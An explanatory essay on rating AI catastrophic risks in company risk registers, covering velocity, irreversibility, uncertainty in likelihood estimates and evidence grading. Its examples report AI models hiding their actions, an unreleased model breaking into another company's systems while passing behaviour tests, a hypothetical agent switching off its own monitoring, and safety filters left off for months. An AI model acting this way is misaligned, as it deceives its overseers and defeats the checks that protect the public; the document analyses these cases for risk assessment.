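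Some risk managers already rate velocity, the time from trigger to serious harm. COSO, an American body founded by accounting and auditing associations, included "speed of onset" in *Risk Assessment in Practice* (2012), a guide for company risk managers. Its sample scale runs from 1, for risks that take a year or more to develop, to 5, for those that strike with little or no warning. Risk managers can apply such a scale quickly, but they also need to know how long their company would take to respond. If serious harm follows two weeks after the trigger, a company that can respond in an hour has enough time, but one that needs a month does not.

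In *Risk and control velocity*, a master's report on workplace safety, Parkin (2022) argues that risk management has left out time, and defines terms for the speed of both risks and controls. A comparison between these speeds also seems implicit in the European Commission's code, which describes a high-velocity risk as one that can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations".

In the stolen-weights example, suppose the thieves need 14 days between copying the weights and attacking the grid. The company reviews its storage logs once a week, so it may take 7 days to notice the theft. It needs 2 more days to confirm the theft and 1 day to warn the grid operators. The warning could therefore come on day 10, leaving the operators 4 days to prepare. If the company reviewed its logs once a month, the warning could come on day 33, 19 days after the attack, even though the thieves moved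 no faster.

### Eleven months without filters

Detecting a problem can take much longer than fixing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker.

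A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received a record of the traffic. A register might have listed blocking and logging as two controls, with logging to catch whatever got past the filters. Here one mistake disabled both, so the company also lost its best chance of noticing that the blocking was off.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search every message people had sent during those months. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

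Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The available evidence supports this, but it is limited because staff could only read what the model had flagged. Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". For a velocity rating, the eleven months before anyone noticed the gap matter most, because someone who needed three weeks of help from an unfiltered model could have finished long before then.

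The Next Web also describes a shorter incident on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access had been open for several weeks. A 90-minute response time would look excellent in a register but would omit almost all of the time during which harm was possible.

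Response-time targets call for the same caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most urgent alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. These targets are fast for an organisation, but the clock starts only when the monitoring has found something, whereas a register should start it at the trigger.

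### Slow catastrophes

Critics can object that a velocity rating pushes slow disasters down the list. On COSO's scale, a sudden service outage gets a 5 and a loss of human control that unfolds over 20 years gets a 1. If a company includes the velocity rating in a total score, the slow catastrophe ranks lower for a reason unrelated to its severity. Slow disasters already tend to get little attention because no single day seems urgent.

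AI developers' tests already lean towards sudden events. Chin discusses six catastrophic risks and notes that developers usually base their capability tests on three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is not one of the three, perhaps because a test of a single model can hardly measure a change across a whole society, rather than because the change is slow.

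The WBGU's criteria treat time in the opposite way to COSO's. They count a "delay effect", a long gap between the first event and the damage, as a reason for concern. Klinke and Renn name one of their risk types after Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. This type covers likely and severe harms, such as climate change, that people ignore because the damage comes much later.

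The two approaches are easier to reconcile if the register compares time to onset with response time. A fast harm is dangerous because it arrives before the response, and so can a slow one if the response never starts or takes even longer. Gradual loss of control might take 20 years, but people still won't react in time if nobody can detect it or if rebuilding lost skills takes 30 years. It then deserves a high rating despite its slow onset.

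This makes the rating harder to estimate. A company can time a server shutdown, but it can't run a drill for retraining a civil service. COSO's simpler scale has the advantage that different people will usually give the same rating.

### How developers and regulators use these ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses speed and irreversibility to help decide which dangers to track most closely. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk meets this last criterion if people would feel the severe harm immediately or if no feasible measure could put it right, so a slow harm can meet it too.

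This test only decides whether a risk is included, so it doesn't separate a harm that takes an hour from one that takes a day. OpenAI describes AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the research that produces better models, as "potentially irremediable". Its most serious threshold for that category depends partly on speed. A model reaches it if, for several months, it produces a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for example in four weeks. OpenAI is concerned that new risks could then appear faster than it could find and reduce them through oversight, which is the same comparison between onset and response.

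In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that a threat must meet all five criteria before the framework applies. The "irremediable" half of the last criterion does little to bring gradual loss of control under the framework if nobody can measure the capability that would cause it. OpenAI has a second list, "Research Categories", for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, but it makes weaker commitments about them.

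A harm that builds up slowly and might still be repaired fails the last criterion, however large it becomes. Manipulation of public opinion could be an example. Fortune (2025) reports that the April 2025 revision moved manipulation risks out of the framework, and that OpenAI would handle them through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The speed criterion may not have influenced that decision.

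The criterion may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI has a separate document for European and Californian rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes estimates of the severity and probability of harm, and says the company considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

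The European rules also use speed and irreversibility mainly at the start of the process, when developers identify which risks count as systemic. Appendix 1.2.2 of the European Commission's code lists six "contributing characteristics" for them to consider, including high velocity and difficulty of reversal. The other four are whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities, whether it grows with the model's reach, whether it can set off further risks, and whether a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

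Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation always count as systemic risks, so a developer doesn't have to analyse their speed or reversibility to identify them. The estimate required in the next step covers only probability and severity. Speed and reversibility can still matter later, because developers must consider what they learned during identification when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. But the European Commission prescribes no scale for either, so a developer could comply without recording which risks are irreversible.

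Other developers go a little further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models under separate headings, but concludes that mitigation is likely for both. NVIDIA's framework scores a risk's duration and speed.

### A four-level scale for each rating

Words like "rapid" and "permanent" are vague enough to allow wishful thinking, so each level of a scale needs to be defined by a fact that someone else can check. The scales below follow the definitions above and are a suggestion, not an existing standard.

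| Level | Irreversibility | Fact to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can fully undo the harm | A comparable case in which someone did so |
| 2 | People can undo part of it, or all of it only in theory | A comparable partial recovery, or a plan that nobody has tried |
| 3 | The main harm is permanent, but society can stop it from spreading and can recover | The institutions that would do this, and a comparable case in which they did |
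| 4 | The main harm is permanent, and the people or institutions needed for recovery are gone or powerless | The reason recovery would fail, or the lack of any comparable recovery |

| Level | Velocity | Fact to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm takes more than 10 times as long as detection and response | Times from a drill or a real incident |
| 2 | It takes 2 to 10 times as long | Times from a drill or a real incident |
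| 3 | It takes as long, or up to twice as long | Times from a drill or a real incident |
| 4 | It arrives before the response is complete, or nobody has shown that they could detect it | The measured delay, or the lack of a working detection method |

The stolen weights entry gets 1 for irreversibility if its main harm is the $2 billion in damage, because operators have fully restored power after large blackouts. If the blackout killed more than 50 people, the deaths alone would put the entry in the highest severity class, and its irreversibility rating would rise to 3. If a drill has confirmed that the company needs 10 days to respond, the velocity rating is 3, because 14 days is 1.4 times that. With an immediate alert, the response would take about 3 days and the velocity rating would fall to 2.

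A biological attack that causes a pandemic scores 3 for irreversibility if society recovers. It scores 4 for velocity at a company that might take eleven months to notice the misuse. Gradual loss of control could score 4 on both scales, but the irreversibility rating would be based on an argument about the future rather than a comparable case. The register should show this next to the rating.

The register should record both the onset time and the response time next to the velocity rating, because the ratings will change as the facts change. Better monitoring, for example, shortens the response time but not the onset time. Companies should also check their severity scale before they add an irreversibility rating, because some scales already include irreversible harm in the description of the top class.

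## How uncertain the likelihood estimate is

The invented company's register lists a 0.8% yearly chance of the stolen-weights scenario, just low enough that the model's release doesn't go to the board. A reader can't tell from that figure whether the staff had good reasons to rule out 0.1% or 5%. An estimate's uncertainty is the range of likelihoods that remain plausible, and for a catastrophic entry that range is often wider than a whole likelihood class.

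### What a single figure hides

Two entries can have the same likelihood of 0.8% even though one estimate is much more uncertain than the other. Suppose the company owns 10,000 hard drives and about 80 of them fail each year. Next year's failure rate will probably be between 0.6% and 1%. But nobody has ever stolen the company's weights, so the staff might consider any likelihood of theft from 0.05% to 5% plausible. Another year of data would hardly change the estimate for the drives, while a week of hired testers trying to steal the weights might change the theft estimate tenfold. With a range, managers can therefore also see where more information is worth paying for.

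Readers need to know what a range covers. "0.05% to 5%" might be the lowest and highest figures anyone suggested in a meeting, or it might be a 90% range, which means the staff think there is a 90% chance that the right value lies inside it. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. In psychology experiments, their 90% ranges usually contain the right answer much less than 90% of the time.

A probability distribution also shows how plausible each value in the range is. Two analysts might agree on a range of 0.05% to 5%, even though one thinks values near the bottom are far more likely and the other thinks values near the top are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, because a single level would have hidden how unsure the expert was.

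### Why the mean can be far above the median

Suppose the company asks five specialists for the yearly chance of the stolen-weights scenario with all controls in place. Four say 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.8% and 2%. The fifth thinks the controls would do little against a patient thief and says 12%, the same as the estimate before controls. The median is 0.8% and the mean is 3.04%.

If the company considers the five answers equally plausible, it should use the mean to calculate expected loss. Among 1,000 companies in the same position, with each answer correct for 200 of them, about 30 (3%) would suffer a successful attack each year, including 24 of the 200 for which 12% is correct. At $2 billion in damage per attack, each company's expected loss is about $61 million a year, compared with $16 million using the median. The mean also puts the entry in likelihood class 3, which raises its score from 10 to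 15 and sends the release to the board.

The gap between mean and median grows with the uncertainty. Likelihoods can't fall below zero but can be many times higher than the median, so the distribution often has a long upper tail that raises the mean. If the median is 1% and the 90% range runs from 0.1% to 10%, a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) has a mean of about 2.7%. If the range runs only from 0.5% to 2%, the mean is about 1.1%.

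One objection to the mean is that it gives too much power to whoever names the highest number. The other four specialists' estimates average 0.8%, so the fifth specialist's estimate decides whether the board sees the entry. The median would prevent this, but it would ignore the fifth specialist even if that person is the only one who has tested the controls. The company should find out why the fifth specialist disagrees before it chooses a formula.

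### When the analysis itself is wrong

Very low estimates have a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about events such as a disaster caused by a particle collider, for which scientists had calculated tiny probabilities. Their argument has three premises:

1. An analysis gives a very low probability of catastrophe, such as one in a million, if the analysis is sound.
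2. There is some chance that it isn't sound, such as 1%. The theory, the model or the calculation could be wrong.
3. If it isn't sound, the catastrophe has some other probability, such as 1%.

The total risk is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is: 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times higher than the scientists' result, and almost all of it comes from the case in which their analysis is wrong. If they refined their result from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would hardly change.

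A likelihood estimate can be wrong because the analysis behind it is flawed. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. An analysis can also fail because a fact it relies on is false. For eleven months, anyone who calculated the risk from Anthropic's contractor platforms on the assumption that the filters were running would have been wrong. In *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, Gioino (2026) reports testimony from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they would behave as intended, and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done.

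The third premise is the weak one. A flaw in the analysis doesn't make the catastrophe likely. A student who gets the right answer by a faulty method still has the right answer, and a corrected analysis could even give a lower risk. The total depends almost entirely on the figure that people assume for this case:

| Risk if the analysis is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One in a million | One in a million |
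| One in 10,000 | About one in 500,000 |
| 1% | About one in 10,000 |
| 10% | About one in 1,000 |

The figure should be the likelihood a reasonable person would assign without the analysis. For a collider, it is low because cosmic rays have been hitting planets and stars at very high energies for billions of years without destroying them. New AI models have no comparable record, so their likelihood estimates depend more on the analysis.

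A register sometimes contains a natural figure to use in this correction. For stolen weights, the drop from 12% to 0.8% depends on controls that might not work. If there is a 10% chance that they don't, and the risk then returns to 12%, the total is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 12%, or 1.92%, which is enough to send the entry to the board. The fifth specialist was making much the same argument, so the company shouldn't also apply this correction to the mean of all five answers, because that would count the failure of the controls twice.

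Doubt about an analysis can also lower a risk estimate, but it reduces a large estimate by a much smaller factor than it raises a tiny one. If an analysis puts a risk at 30% but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were flawed, the overall estimate is still about 24%.

A company that needs a very low total probability can look for a second, independent analysis. If each analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the original example falls to about two in a million. But independence is hard to achieve when the same staff write both analyses or both rely on the same tests.

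### How far apart estimates for AI are

Published estimates of the likelihood of AI catastrophes seem to differ enormously. Saeri and Graham's study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10% for 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming no further AI-specific precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

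By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts saw a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute also publishes automated forecasts, which are the median answers of four leading AI models. In September 2026 these were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The highest Delphi figure is about 70 times the institute's expert figure for the same year.

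| | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Forecasting Research Institute, AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Outcome | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | Similar to the question for the AI models | At least 10% of humanity killed, with AI as the immediate cause |
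| Date of answers | September to November 2025 | May to June 2026 | September 2026 |

Much of this gap comes from the definitions. Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the institute's death threshold is over 800 times the Delphi one. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also meets the Delphi threshold, even if nobody dies. Someone could believe without contradiction that AI has a 20% chance of causing that much damage by 2030 and a 0.3% chance of killing 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions also produced lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

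The format of the question may also affect the estimate. When people divide points among boxes, they tend to put some in every box, and an even split among five boxes would give the catastrophic level 20%. The Delphi averages differ between risks, so the experts didn't simply split their points evenly. Still, people asked directly for the chance of a million deaths might give a much lower number than people dividing points among boxes.

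The experts in the Delphi study also chose their own areas of expertise and rated only those, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Some had volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people the researchers invited by email or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts, and subject specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with strong track records. But specialists may also know about dangers that generalists miss.

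The Delphi figures are means and the institute's automated figures are medians. These can differ widely, as with the five specialists, whose answers had a mean of 3.04% and a median of 0.8%. The assumptions about precautions also differ. A forecast of what will actually happen already includes the effect of whatever people will do to prevent it, whereas the Delphi experts gave their 21.5% for dangerous capabilities on the assumption that people will do nothing new. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

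The published figures don't show how much of the gap would remain if one group answered both questions, but they do contain clearer cases of disagreement. For 2050, the four AI models gave answers to the same question ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. In the Delphi study, the experts disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level, especially for risks without a historical record. The study's 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities measures how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, so it can be narrow even when the individual answers are far apart.

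Copying these figures into a register unchanged would be a mistake. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the Delphi study, notes that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But a company can compare that 10% with its own threshold only if both use the same definition of catastrophe. It also can't combine the 18 risks by multiplying probabilities as if the risks were independent. If they were, and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The researchers warn against inferring a high combined probability, because they never asked for one and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the risk areas also overlap, so a single biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

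Nobody can yet check how accurate the automated forecasts are for distant dates such as 2050. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on the institute's benchmark, which is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve soon enough to score. The models may also have learned from the same published estimates that human experts use, so their agreement with those experts may add little evidence.

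### What developers told New York City

When the New York City Council questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about AI safety on 5 October 2026, its speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the risk from AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of them could give a number. According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer didn't know, and thought it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Meta's Shane Cahill did not have the "precise quantifiable framework" to hand, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*.

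Dwyer's answer is partly right. A company that would refuse to train a model at any risk above 1% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10% or 20%, but it does need to know whether the risk is above 1%. Dwyer also told the Council that companies should train only models for which they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control. To decide whether a case is strong enough, someone has to judge how likely it is to be wrong, which is a probability estimate even if nobody writes it down.

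Menin's question was also hard to answer well because, as reported, it specified neither an event nor a period. The former employees who testified were more willing to give estimates. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control on the current path. The press reports don't say what period either estimate covers, so neither could go into a register without further questions. The company representatives were policy staff, and their colleagues may have better figures, so the representatives' answers show only that the companies didn't have a number ready for the public.

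### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Some researchers doubt that a number would have helped. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. They argue that advanced AI is harder still because nobody can list all the events, and that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when the set of outcomes is itself unknown. Doctors who test a new drug know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

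They also warn against assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. A company that estimates likelihood only from past AI incidents would make this mistake.

Carpenter and colleagues still propose using numbers. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would publish the results, and the groups would then start again with a new scenario, so the collection of scenarios with estimates would keep growing. The groups should stay independent so that the people who invent a scenario don't also decide how likely it is.

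The model for this is an exercise American insurers already carry out. The government gave them a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and asked them to estimate their losses. It didn't ask how likely the attack was, which is harder to estimate. The exercise shows that specialists can put a cost on something that has never happened, but it gives less support for their ability to estimate its probability.

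Researchers who model AI risks, such as Campos and colleagues, also ask for estimates of detailed scenarios. "A criminal group steals the weights within a year and uses the model to attack a power grid" is specific enough for people to break into steps and argue about each one. This answers much of the objection for individual entries, but not for the register as a whole, because the total for the listed scenarios leaves out scenarios nobody has thought of.

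Defining an event by its harm is another way to work without a complete list of scenarios. By 2050 it should be fairly clear whether a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, even if nobody in 2026 had imagined how it would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's question therefore has a meaning, though people could still dispute whether AI was the cause. Forecasters lack a good basis for choosing between 0.3% and 3%, which is a reason to give a wide range but doesn't make the question meaningless.

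A company that refuses to give a number is still making a judgement about likelihood. In the earlier two-period example, releasing the model was better than never releasing it only if the chance of danger was below 12.5%. A company that releases such a model after weighing the consequences is acting as if the chance is lower than that. If the company writes down its estimate, other people can challenge it.

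The remaining danger is false precision. A manager may trust "0.8%" more than "unlikely", even if both come from the same guess. Writing "0.1% to 12%" makes this mistake much less likely. When the range is so wide that it supports almost any decision, the company should say so and rely more on safeguards that don't depend on the estimate, such as the deterministic guarantees used in other high-risk industries.

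### What to record in the register

For the stolen-weights entry, the company could replace its single likelihood figure with the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Thieves copy the weights and use the model to cause over $1 billion in damage |
| Period | One year from the date of the estimate |
| Assumptions | No change to the current model or controls |
| Range | 0.1% to 12%, the lowest and highest of five estimates |
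| Mean and median | 3.04% and 0.8% |
| Method | Five specialists estimated separately, with equal weight for each |
| Dissent | One specialist says 12%, because the controls might not stop a patient thief; without this estimate, the mean is 0.8% |

The dissent field is the one companies are most likely to leave out, because meetings usually end with an agreed figure. It should include the reason for the dissent and, where possible, a test that would settle it. In this case, the company could hire testers to try to reach the weights with an engineer's login. The fifth specialist may lower the estimate if the testers fail repeatedly, and the other four should raise theirs if the testers succeed.

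The company also has to decide in advance which figure in the range it will compare with its thresholds, or its staff could choose the low end whenever they want an entry to pass. For decisions based on expected loss, that figure should be the mean. The register needs a separate grade for the evidence, because five specialists can give similar estimates even when they are all guessing.

Estimates should have a date because the assumptions behind them can change quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute told its four AI models to assume faster progress in AI capabilities over the next six months than they expected, the probability they gave for a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A developer that releases a more capable model should therefore ask its specialists for new estimates, even if its controls haven't changed.

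## How strong the evidence behind an estimate is

Two entries can have the same likelihood but very different confidence grades, because one estimate rests on much stronger evidence than the other.

Suppose an AI developer's register lists two events at 1% each. The first is a software update taking the company's service offline, which happened with 50 of the last 5,000 updates. The second is an AI agent switching off its own monitoring during a long task. Nobody has counted such cases, and the 1% comes from a single meeting. The staff think they learned about as much from the meeting as they would have from watching 100 tasks, so they treat the estimate as 1 case in 100. The company then watches 100 more updates and 100 tasks, and adds the results to what it had before.

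| Entry | Before | After 5 failures in 100 | After no failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update causes an outage | 50 in 5,000 = 1% | 55 in 5,100 = 1.08% | 50 in 5,100 = 0.98% |
| Agent switches off monitoring | 1 in 100 = 1% | 6 in 200 = 3% | 1 in 200 = 0.5% |

The outage estimate hardly changes, while the agent estimate triples or halves because it was based on so little evidence. If the meeting had counted as evidence from only 20 tasks, five failures would have raised the agent estimate to 4.3%. A manager should review the agent entry sooner and avoid any plan that works only if the 1% estimate is right.

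Weak evidence usually leaves a wide range of plausible likelihoods, though people who are all guessing can still give similar estimates. Good evidence can also support a wide range. For example, months of testing might show that a company's controls stop criminal groups but not a government's hackers. The chance of theft would then depend on whether a government tries, so the company would have good reason to keep the range wide.

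### Three grading systems

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to describe findings of very uneven quality. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out its method for doing this in a guidance note for authors. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and grade agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two grades to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The note gives no fixed formula for this choice, but confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement.

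Likelihood has a separate scale, on which "very unlikely" means 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. Authors can give a probability without mentioning confidence only if their confidence is high or very high.

For the stolen-weights entry, the first invented company has five specialists' estimates and a description of controls that nobody has tested against an intruder. The evidence is limited and agreement is low, with estimates ranging from 0.1% to 12%, so confidence is very low. The company could still call its mean estimate of 3% "very unlikely", but it would have to add "very low confidence".

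Roger Flage and Terje Aven (2009), in *Expressing and Communicating Uncertainty in Relation to Quantitative Risk Analysis*, grade the "strength of knowledge" behind a probability. They ask four questions:

- Are the assumptions reasonable?
- Are there plenty of reliable data?
- Do experts broadly agree?
- Do people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it accurately?

Knowledge is strong if every relevant answer is yes. It is weak if even one answer is clearly no, and moderate otherwise. The stolen-weights entry is weak because the company has no data on thefts of its own weights and its specialists disagree. Its strongest answer is to the fourth question, since security specialists know a lot about how intruders steal files.

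Nearly every catastrophic AI entry would get a "weak" on this test, so the grade does little to distinguish them. The four answers are more useful because they show what to work on. For example, hired testers could check the assumption that the controls work, and their results might settle the disagreement, but they couldn't supply a long record of real thefts.

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed the third system, NUSAP, in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, which together describe a figure. For stolen weights, the numeral is 3.04, the unit is percent per year, and the spread is 0.1% to 12%. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, such as "could be several times too high or too low". The pedigree describes how people arrived at the figure. Reviewers grade it from 0 to 4 on each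 row of a matrix, which has four rows in a common version.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 4 | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No clear link to the quantity of interest | The quantity itself | 4: the specialists estimated the scenario itself |
| Empirical basis | Crude speculation | Large sample of direct measurements | 1: educated guesses |
| Method | No visible rigour | Best available practice | 2: separate estimates with equal weights |
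| Validation | None | Comparison with independent measurements | 0: nobody has checked the estimate |

The scores add up to 7 out of 16, or 44%, which makes an unchecked guess look respectable. The specialists answered the right question, but that doesn't make up for the missing validation. The register should therefore show all four scores, or the lowest one, instead of an average.

The systems also treat agreement differently. Suppose the fifth specialist, who said 12%, leaves the company. The remaining estimates run from 0.1% to 2%, so the IPCC grade could rise. It shouldn't, because nobody has learned anything new about the controls. Flage and Aven's grade would stay weak because there are still no data, and the pedigree scores wouldn't change. Agreement means more in climate science, where many research groups have collected separate data, than among colleagues at one company. For a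 small team, the pedigree matrix is the least likely of the three to give a misleadingly high grade, although it takes the most work.

### What readers make of the grades

People misread even the IPCC's likelihood words. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret these words. Participants took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but their readings were more accurate when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

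Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested evidence grades more directly in *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information about COVID-19*. In two randomised experiments, 2,140 people in the United States saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces transmission of the virus. Some versions described the evidence as high or low quality, and others gave no grade. People told the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective, though the differences were small. People given no grade responded much like those told the evidence was high quality.

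People may assume that an ungraded estimate is solid, which is a good reason to grade every entry. But a low grade could also mislead them. Participants in the experiments thought less of a benefit when the evidence for it was weak. The experiments didn't test whether managers react the same way to risks, but a manager who did would worry less about a poorly understood catastrophe, even though its true likelihood might be higher than the estimate.

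Specialists may be better at interpreting confidence ratings. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) splits confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. In its experiments, each of these affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions, and inexperienced forecasters could tell the three apart. However, Janzwood (2020) found in *Confident, Likely, or Both?* that the distinctions between the IPCC's scales were still unclear a decade after the guidance note. A register could avoid some of this confusion by adding a sentence to each grade, such as "a test of the controls could change this estimate tenfold".

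### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates catastrophic risks in words in its risk reports, and its labels sometimes mix the size of a risk with doubt about it. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, it changed the rating to "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had seen a model take unwanted actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of that model had, in rare cases, hidden what they were doing. In August, Anthropic changed the rating to "low".

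Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, paraphrases the reasoning differently, saying that the claims in Anthropic's report support "very low" but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Both accounts can be true if the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its argument.

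However, the August report's argument for "very low" applies only to misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's hidden or visible reasoning serves goals that a reasonable person would clearly object to. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and adds that any catastrophic harm from it is "likely to be mitigated". The low expected harm and the likely mitigation could together make the remaining risk very low.

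But Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" as well. The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz notes, Claim 8 alone would keep the overall rating from falling below "low". Although increased uncertainty was a reason for the new label, the label would probably have been "low" without it.

The February and August labels also cover different models and use different definitions of sabotage. February's assessment focused on Claude Opus 4.6, and August's on two more capable models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. According to Mowshowitz, the August definition excludes honest mistakes, so the label rose despite the narrower definition. The labels don't show how much of the rise came from stronger models, from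 the incidents or from doubts about the argument.

### Should doubt raise the level?

There is a good case for letting doubt raise the risk level. Journalists and board members repeat the label, and a change from "very low" to "low" made news when a longer list of limitations wouldn't have. Doubt can also raise the risk itself, because the likelihood could be much higher if the analysis is flawed. Mowshowitz agrees with the choice of "low" and would have wanted it even if every claim in the argument had seemed right.

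A company needs stronger controls if its model has become more dangerous, but better tests if its existing ones have stopped working. A single label for both the risk level and the strength of the evidence doesn't show which has happened. It also makes later changes hard to interpret, because a return to "very low" could mean either a safer model or a better test. If staff have already used a mean that includes the bad cases, raising the level again for uncertainty counts the same uncertainty twice.

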